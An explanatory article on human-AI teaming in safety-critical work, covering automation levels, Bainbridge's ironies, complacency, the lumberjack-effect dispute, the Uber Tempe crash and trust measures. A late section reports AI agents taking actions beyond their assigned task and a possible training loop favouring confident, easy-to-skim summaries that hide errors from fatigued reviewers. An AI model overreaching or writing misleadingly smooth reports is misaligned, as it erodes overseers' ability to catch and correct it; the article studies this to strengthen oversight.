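# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical work: how performance and responsibility are divided

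## How safety-critical work is divided between people and machines

Human-AI teaming is the sharing of a task between people and automated systems. It is now common in safety-critical work, where an error can kill. Airline pilots fly with autopilots, radiologists read scans with image-analysis software, operators monitor nuclear plants that largely regulate themselves, and some cars steer while the driver watches the road. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies these pairings, often treat the people and the machine as one system and measure their joint performance, because a skilled operator and a reliable machine can still work poorly together.

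*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person used to perform. In practice, the handover from person to device is more complicated than this definition makes it sound.

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breast of a woman who has no symptoms. A person or a machine must take the image, look for suspicious patches, decide whether to call the woman back for more tests, and send the letter. A hospital can divide this work in many ways. A radiologist can read the image without help. Software can mark suspicious patches before the radiologist looks, or only after the radiologist has recorded an opinion. It can score every scan for risk, so that one doctor reads the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. It could also clear the lowest-risk scans without any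 doctor seeing them. Even with the same software, the radiologist's job and the mistakes that can get through differ between these arrangements.

### Fitts's list

An early and still famous attempt to divide work between people and machines came from air traffic control. Ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the US board planning the future system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), included eleven statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. They judged that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly and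 applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

Some of the entries were based on measurements. Pilots whom experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft by its instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

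A designer who took the Fitts list literally would give each function to whichever side does it better. In 1951, this would have left the whole reading of a mammogram to the doctor, because the list counted perceiving patterns and exercising judgement as human strengths. Image-analysis software exists because machines can now do some of that work. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, and by 2011 de Winter and Dodou, in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, could cite computers that beat people at recognising faces and reading lips under some conditions.

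An outdated list can be updated, but the more damaging objection is to comparing people with machines at all. De Winter and Dodou describe decades of criticism that once a designer describes a person in a machine's terms, a better machine is always conceivable, and the person is treated as a leftover. The critics Sidney Dekker and David Woods added in 2002 that handing a function to a computer does not remove a human weakness, but gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody planned. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

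De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list, which compares what people and machines do better, as a theory of what engineers do in practice. They argue that engineers automate a function when a machine does it better and otherwise mostly leave it alone. That description seems right, but it gives designers little help with the work left to people.

### Levels and stages of automation

Dividing functions into "his" and "its" also omits the cases in between. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank found many such cases at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles. An operator could record a routine for a mechanical arm, such as unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, start it with one button, and take back control by pulling on the stick. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets the goals, watches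 whether the process is running normally, and steps in when it is not.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) arranged the possible divisions of work between people and machines on a scale of ten levels. The later, more familiar wording of the scale is roughly as follows.

1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
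3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
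10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety because if a distracted person does nothing, the process stops at level 5 but continues at level 6.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's level descriptions more seriously than expected. One difficulty is that any gain for the machine counts as a loss for the person, because the scale has only one dimension. Another is that the scale covers only decisions and actions. It leaves out software that marks patches on a mammogram, which does part of the reading but proposes no action.

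*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

| Stage | Little automation of the mammogram | Much automation of the mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A radiographer sets the exposure and checks the picture | The scanner sets the exposure and rejects blurred pictures |
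| Analysis | The radiologist searches the image | Software marks patches and scores the risk of cancer |
| Choice | The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman | Software issues the verdict |
| Action | A clerk books the visit and writes the letter | The booking system does both |

The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, counting both the stages it covers and its authority within each. The idea is useful but rough, because the model does not always determine which of two systems is more automated. For example, one program might mark every suspicious patch and let the doctor decide whether to recall the patient, while another might show no marks and give only a verdict, which the doctor may overrule.

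Some researchers also doubt how well the scheme fits real control rooms. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The stages are still useful for describing what a machine does, but they are not enough to predict what the people around it will do.

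### The roles that remain for people

Fitts and colleagues imagined four arrangements for air traffic control: full automation, automation with a human monitor, automation that leaves certain critical functions to people, and human control with better data and displays. Describing today's systems requires slightly finer categories.

When a machine only advises, the person doing the task makes the decision. A radiologist, for example, reads the scan, considers the software's marks and signs the report. In other work, the machine cannot act until a person approves each action. A nurse, for example, must confirm the dose that a pump has calculated before the pump delivers it.

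A person who supervises with power to intervene watches a process that carries on unless they act. Examples are a pilot watching the autopilot and a driver who must keep watching the road while the car keeps its lane and distance. A person standing by as a fallback doesn't have to watch continuously but must be able to take over when the system signals, as in a car that drives itself on the motorway while the user may look away. A remote helper can assist without taking control. For example, when a driverless taxi stops at a blocked street, a helper in a control centre may suggest a way round without steering the car.

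One person can move through several of these roles in an hour, which is part of the difficulty. A takeover is the return of control from the machine to the person, whether the machine signals for it or the person starts it. Human oversight is an assigned duty to watch a machine's work and correct or stop it, which some laws now require.

A person assigned to supervise an AI system may lack the time or understanding to do it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews the conclusions of a NATO working group, which listed what a person needs for meaningful control of an AI system: freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave.

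### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people so often end up as supervisors and fallbacks for machines. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them by automating whatever they know how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to give to a machine, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

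Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but skill fades without use. Bainbridge observed that experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. By the time an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

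Operators' knowledge also fades, and they need time to learn the current state of a process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Human-factors researchers now use the term "situation awareness" for a person's current knowledge of what a process is doing, what that means and what will happen next. An operator who must act within a minute of an alarm has not had that much time to build this knowledge.

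Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automatic systems reliably. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

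Bainbridge argued that operators are given "an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than they do, then asks them to check its decisions. They cannot follow the decisions in real time. At most they can judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and their judgement is a weak test if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for those decisions.

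She proposed different remedies for different situations. Where shutdown is simple, the plant should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds in seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Elsewhere, operators need regular hands-on control or simulator practice, though a simulator can teach only general strategies for unforeseen faults. The most successful systems, which almost never need a person to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

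*Ironies of Automation* is a short argumentative paper that reports no experiment of its own, and much of its argument had been made before. De Winter and Dodou point out that Fitts and colleagues, in their 1951 report, had urged "great caution" about expecting people to monitor complex machines and take over from them, and had predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose manual skill. Designers mostly forgot these warnings, though they remembered the report's list. Fitts and colleagues even proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for example with equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

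Bainbridge's reasoning also applies to reading mammograms, except that the radiologist stays in practice. If software clears the plainly normal scans, the cases left for her are the difficult ones. Bainbridge noted that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since applied Bainbridge's idea to their own profession. They use "irony" for any solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve, and apply the term to the profession's standard remedies, including training and procedures.

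### Teammate or tool

Many researchers hope to escape the ironies by designing the machine as a partner. A committee of experts defended that word in the National Academies report on AI for US military operations. The committee defined a team as a group of interdependent members, each with a role and responsibilities, who pursue a common goal. By this definition, a soldier's rifle, helmet and map are not teammates, because the soldier depends heavily on them but they don't depend on the soldier. People who each report separately to the same officer are not a team either.

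Teaming in this sense differs from using a tool in three ways. People and machines depend on each other's work as it unfolds, their goals are compatible, though not necessarily the same, and each can predict what the other will do and need.

The third requirement has proved the hardest to build. The National Academies committee describes a study in which a software agent joined two people in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people gradually began to behave the same way as the agent, and coordination broke down across the whole team. A Fitts-style comparison of abilities would not have revealed this fault, because each member could do its own job.

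Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks that calling a machine a "teammate" does harm. He wrote in 2021 that a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but that designers may be unable to deliver one and users may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as supertools, tele-bots and active appliances, which make it clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. Talk of teammates also makes it easier to let the machine share the blame for an accident and to lose sight of the people who chose, built and supervised it.

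The committee replied that armies have long worked with dogs and sea mammals without regarding them as soldiers. It used "teammate" without implying a human-like mind or equal authority, and treated who commands the team as a separate question from who belongs to it. It advised against giving AI systems human-like features and accepted that, for ethical and practical reasons, the human should be in charge.

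The two sides agree about control but disagree about whether to describe AI as a teammate. The committee's case is stronger for research, since the aircraft study exposed a failure that someone studying a mere tool would probably not have looked for. Shneiderman's point is stronger when the word is used with the people who operate these systems. A pilot or nurse who hears "teammate" may expect the back-up that a human colleague would give, but the committee itself conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell substantially short of its criteria for an effective teammate.

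### Terms for success and failure

The National Academies committee thought the common assumption that a human-AI team will outperform both of its members would hold only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time. Researchers distinguish augmentation, in which the team outperforms the person alone, from synergy, in which it outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. Synergy is much harder to achieve when the machine is good.

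Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects the machine's output. Trust is what the person reports feeling about the machine, and it can differ from reliance. Trust calibration is how closely both match the machine's actual reliability, case by case and over time. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" result from the software shows overreliance, and one who dismisses a correct warning shows underreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to use the machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead a radiologist to miss a tumour because the software did not flag it (an omission error), or to call a healthy woman back for more tests because the software wrongly flagged her scan (a commission error).

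A missed cancer and a needless recall do different harm, so counting errors is not enough. An error profile records which errors a system makes, how often, on which cases and with what consequences. Error dependence is how much the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. If the radiologist and the software overlook the same faint tumours, having both check a scan adds little protection.

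Some hospitals may try to keep a clinician's judgement independent by having her record an opinion before the software shows its result. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which is any procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. The safety case should address whether such a measure makes the whole arrangement safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

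## Why people lose track of a process they only supervise

A plant operator might supervise an automatic controller that keeps a tank at the right level. At first she checks the gauge every few minutes. The level is always right and she has other work, so after a month she checks it every half hour and otherwise counts on the alarm. Her knowledge of the tank is now up to half an hour old. One day a valve sticks and no alarm sounds. She notices late, and either has to work out what the tank is doing and how the controller has been responding before she can act, or acts at once on outdated knowledge and makes things worse.

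In the usual account, people lose track of a process they supervise because reliable automation leads them to look less often at the raw information. Their situation awareness weakens, and when something fails they respond late or wrongly. Bainbridge had described most of this by 1983, but without experiments of her own. Researchers have since tested the steps in this account, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

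### Vigilance and complacency

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited is an example of what psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in Britain in the 1940s by asking people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Researchers have since found the same decline in people who look for network intrusions, operate semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

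Complacency is a different problem because the operator is still able to spot a fault but doesn't look for one. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, repeats an aviation definition of complacency as a lapse of vigilance based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of these consequences. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between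 low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant caught substantially fewer of its failures than people supervising one whose reliability changed. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

Boredom can't explain this pattern, because the people with the dullest job did best. Detection was worse when people had other work to do and the automation behaved consistently. Half an hour may be too short to produce much of a vigilance decrement, though, so someone who watches a single screen through a night shift could still experience one. Employers usually automate a task to free the operator for other work, which recreates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

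According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not correct this.

Calling an operator "complacent" sounds like a criticism of her character, and it is often unfair. If an automated controller has been right a thousand times, an operator with three other tasks is sensible to look at those first. She deserves criticism only if she checks the controller less often than its record and the harm a missed failure could cause would justify, and most operators can't work out how often that is.

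The evidence is weaker for the next step, that people who look less at a process know less about it. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition of situation awareness most of the field uses, acknowledged in 2024 that some experiments had found better awareness under more automation, although most had found worse. In her explanation, automation frees people's attention, and they know more if they use the spare time to look around, but less once other tasks compete for that time.

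### The lumberjack effect

If supervision weakens awareness, people should be worse prepared for a machine's failure when the machine does more of the job. Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to give better results while it works and worse results when it fails, a pattern they called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

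The experiments covered very different tasks, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment. Working by hand ranked lowest, and a system ranked higher if it had more authority or covered a later stage of the task. This rule was enough to rank the systems in all 18 experiments.

They then ranked the results the same way, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher result and −1 if every step goes with a lower one. Suppose an experiment had three degrees of automation, and people did significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which tied. Tau would be 0.82. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus across experiments.

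| What changed as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | < .001 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

"Failed" here means that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand after a period of reliable support.

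The benefit in routine work is solid, but the drawbacks are less certain. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The stricter two-tailed test would double the p-values to about .06 for performance after a failure and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05. The drop in workload narrowly missed that threshold even on the one-tailed test. Designers also can't use an average tau to predict how many more seconds or errors to expect, because it measures how consistent the ordering is, not how large the differences are.

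Onnasch and colleagues also proposed that most of the harm begins when automation goes from analysing a situation to selecting the action. In a plant, this is the difference between a program that identifies which pump has probably failed and one that recommends a response to the operator or carries it out. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the tau for routine performance rose to +.68, and the tau for performance after a failure fell to −.90.

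Their explanation draws on a well-known finding that people remember better what they have produced themselves. An operator has to keep track of the process to choose each action, but no longer needs to once the automation makes the choices. They therefore advised that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from a failure matters. They did not endorse the popular advice that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk.

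The boundary is psychologically plausible, but the figure of −.90 is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey helped write up both.

### The nuclear crews

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used task experts. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

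Eight crews of three followed written procedures on a computerised system that offered four levels of support, the lowest being fully manual. Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system, during which one relief valve stuck open. The crew could deal with this by closing a block valve, a second valve on the same line. A larger disturbance followed, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, in which the stuck valve could make the plant cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the valve caused trouble again.

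Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than crews with less, and their workload was no lower. Their situation awareness was better, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

The data came from 2002 and were not the only evidence from nuclear simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already reanalysed three other studies. In a French simulator, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the system. In another study, automation took a whole plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers found 17 occasions on which the operators had probably lost track of the process, examined each one with experts, and concluded that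 the expected fall in performance was absent. The third study exposed a problem with the idea of a degree of automation. Six realistic scenarios could be ranked in almost any order, depending on which controllers and interlocks the researchers counted and how they counted them.

One result did not fit their argument. In the experiment with the eight crews, operators reported more trouble keeping up with the procedures and worse cooperation with the automation as the degree of automation rose.

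Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their claim ("DOA" is the degree of automation). Their best objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself goes wrong, for example by suggesting a wrong step. In the experiment, a valve stuck but the procedure system kept working, and automation that works properly might well improve the crew's response to a broken valve.

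They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when something goes wrong. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. They thought the operators' own reports deserved more weight, and they doubted the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and their answers were compared with those of experts. These ratings don't show whether an operator knew the state of the plant, since someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

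In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They conceded that the statistical power might have been somewhat low, so they added comparable data from two more scenarios. They calculated that this raised the power to 94%, and they still found no sign of an effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This answers the complaint about eight crews well, but it doesn't address the complaint that the procedure system never failed.

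Four years later, Endsley accepted most of the criticisms from Wickens and colleagues but rejected the one about the stuck valve, which she thought was representative of many real automation failures. She also objected that crews who met a stuck valve in every scenario would soon expect it, and that they had no second task to distract them. She argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that fail to find it cannot refute it. As evidence from outside the laboratory, she reviewed a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and classified 58% of them as problems of awareness or of being out of the loop.

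Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the crews had to handle several problems at once, and that many never worked out the block-valve solution or were slow to apply it, even after meeting the fault before. They seem to be right about the workload. Endsley's list of accidents is also weaker evidence for a trade-off than it looks, because it leaves out flights on which the crew noticed the automation's mistake and corrected it. The list does show that experienced professionals lose track of automated systems, sometimes fatally, and the simulator results don't contradict that.

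I don't read the dispute as a clear win for either side, so it is better to state what a designer can use.

When automation fails completely and novices have to resume the task by hand, they tend to perform worse the more the automation had been doing, though the evidence for this is modest. When professional crews face a plant fault while their automated procedures keep working, more automation does not seem to hurt their performance. These findings are compatible because they concern different failures. Neither shows how a professional crew would cope if the procedure system gave it a wrong step, which is probably what the owner of a nuclear plant would most like to know.

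### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the valve grew into a broader one about how to define automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define it either too narrowly, counting only breakdowns of the automation itself, or too broadly, counting anything unexpected, and that both make their models less useful.

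A crash near Amsterdam in 2009 shows why the definition matters. A faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 indicated that the aircraft was practically on the ground. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it should on landing, while the aircraft was still on its approach. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died. The throttle worked as designed, so the automation did not fail under the narrow definition.

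Skraaning and Jamieson separated breakdowns within the automation from failures they called systemic, in which sound automation acts on bad inputs or meets conditions its designers had not planned for. Their third category was poor matches between the machine and its users, such as hidden modes of operation. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to consider failures within the whole system of people and machines as well. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how displays convey what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed. Wickens had suggested in slides for NASA that transparent automation could reduce the drop in performance when automation fails, by supporting situation awareness.

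Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the scheme's categories of failure. The complaint is fair, but the researchers largely agreed that their experiments use too few kinds of failure. In a typical experiment the automation fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Pilots and plant operators can also learn when it is likely to fail, which should help them. But people often miss the first failure and catch later ones more reliably, so an experiment with several failures in an afternoon may overstate how well people would do with a system that fails once in ten years.

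### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its one operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and step in if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It did not detect the danger of a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded in the car with 0.2 seconds left.

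No driver can respond to a warning in that time, so in practice the car never alerted the operator to take over, and safety depended on her watching the road. She was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for lacking adequate ways to deal with complacency. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It could check recordings of its operators' behaviour but rarely did. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving.

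The operator in the Uber crash was streaming television at the wheel, which is an extreme case and can't show how ordinary operators behave. The crash still illustrates the risk of relying on continuous monitoring without a safeguard for lapses. Uber's software had a fault that only an attentive person could have made up for, and the company had arranged the work so that it would not find out whether anyone was paying attention.

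### Approving the work of AI agents

The same problem now occurs in office work. AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many ask the user for permission before they act. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and in theory it's safer than the Uber arrangement because the agent can't act if a distracted user does nothing. But a user who has seen the same prompt fifty times may click "yes" without reading it.

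Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the industry calls approval fatigue. Over time, users who do less of the work themselves may also lose the skill to judge it.

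Developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an AI agent did well and train the next version on them, which Bainbridge did not have to worry about. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make mistakes even harder for users to notice.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence comes from older research on automation, studies of people using chatbots, and programmers' accounts of their own experience. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential". Few studies have yet directly measured people approving agents' actions.

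In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions as it worked each saw seven that went beyond the task they had set. Across the group, they approved 96 of these 238 actions, or 40%. That rate is worrying for a safeguard, but it doesn't measure fatigue, because it doesn't show whether people became more careless as the prompts went on. Some may not have understood what they were approving.

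*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some support for both explanations. Of 290 reports of problems with agents, 105 involved the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Problem reports can't show how often approval goes wrong, since people don't file them when nothing goes wrong.

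Software practitioners described fatigue in interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user trusts the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for users to adjust their habits. The distinction between judging results and authorising actions is convincing, but the claim about habits is a guess about the future. Users could learn which few actions deserve a careful look.

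Proposed remedies include asking for approval less often and for larger units of work, setting limits within which the agent may act alone, rotating reviewers, and barring anyone who gains from an approval from granting it. Some of these need testing before anyone relies on them. Among the first 94 participants in the permission experiment, people who wrote rules for the agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of its overreach than people who approved actions one by one. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people safer.

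*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends concentrating human decisions on actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Concentrating decisions this way puts reviewers' limited attention where it is most useful. Relaxing the requirements is reasonable given the agent's record, but it leaves reviewers in a difficult position, because people also learn to stop checking an agent that has behaved well for a long time.

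The most useful proposal from Mitchell and colleagues may be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Uber had no such figure for its operators. An organisation that tracked this catch rate could see whether its reviewers were still reading what they approved, and could give them a break or a different task when it fell.

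## How people decide when to rely on a machine

A reviewer who reads every request from an AI agent still has to decide which ones to approve. Similarly, a radiologist who sees the software's verdict beside a scan has to decide whether to accept it. Even a fully alert radiologist can't tell from the verdict alone whether it is right.

### Trust and reliance

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two mistakes people make in deciding when to rely on a machine. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, and disuse is neglecting one that would help. They thought false alarms were a common cause of disuse, because people who hear too many start to ignore the alarm or switch it off. Disuse is broader than underreliance on a piece of advice, because it includes cases where people never see the advice, such as when a doctor leaves good software switched off.

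*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, is an influential account of how people come to rely on machines. It treats trust as an attitude in which a person expects the machine to help with their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. People base this trust on how well the machine has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. They may reason about this evidence, but they also go by the machine's reputation and their own feelings about the machine.

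In Lee and See's model, trusting a machine leads a person to intend to rely on it, and circumstances such as workload and time pressure affect whether they do. Using the machine gives them new evidence about it, which changes their trust. Distrust can therefore persist after a machine has improved, because someone who never uses it won't find out that it is better.

Besides calibration, Lee and See described resolution and specificity as qualities of well-placed trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. Suppose mammogram software is excellent at finding specks of calcium but poor at finding distorted tissue. If a radiologist trusts it moderately for everything, her trust may be right on average, but she will waste time checking calcium marks and accept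 too many wrong results on distorted tissue.

The trust people report in a machine can differ from how much they rely on it, partly because people don't always know how they will act. In a flight-simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in the 1990s, every pilot who received a false engine warning shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only have reduced its power to idle.

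Reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves. A doctor with modest trust in the software may follow it anyway if she trusts her own judgment even less. People can also rely on a machine for one job but not for another, a difference that a single trust score would hide. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. A team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own, yet still see its suggestions on questions the team discussed.

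Questionnaires may not measure trust separately from other judgements. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK saw an AI system's predictions about skin lesions and rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between .87 and .93.

### Measuring reliance

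The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer matches the machine's. But as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, this does not distinguish people who relied on the machine from those who would have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers therefore record the person's answer before and after the advice, and count how often people who first disagreed with the machine switched to its answer. For numerical estimates, they measure how far the person's estimate moved towards the advice.

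Neither method shows whether the person was right to move. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of such measures, repeats a stricter definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Two rates measure this, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas.

- **Correct switching:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right, the share in which the person switched. Researchers call this relative AI reliance.
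- **Holding firm:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer. Researchers call this relative self-reliance.

People who rarely switch to the machine's answer when it is right are underrelying on it, and those who rarely hold firm when it is wrong are overrelying on it. In an invented example, a radiologist and her software each judge 100 scans as normal or suspicious.

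| First judgements | Scans | What the radiologist does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the software right | 20 | Switches in 14 | 14 |
| Only the radiologist right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

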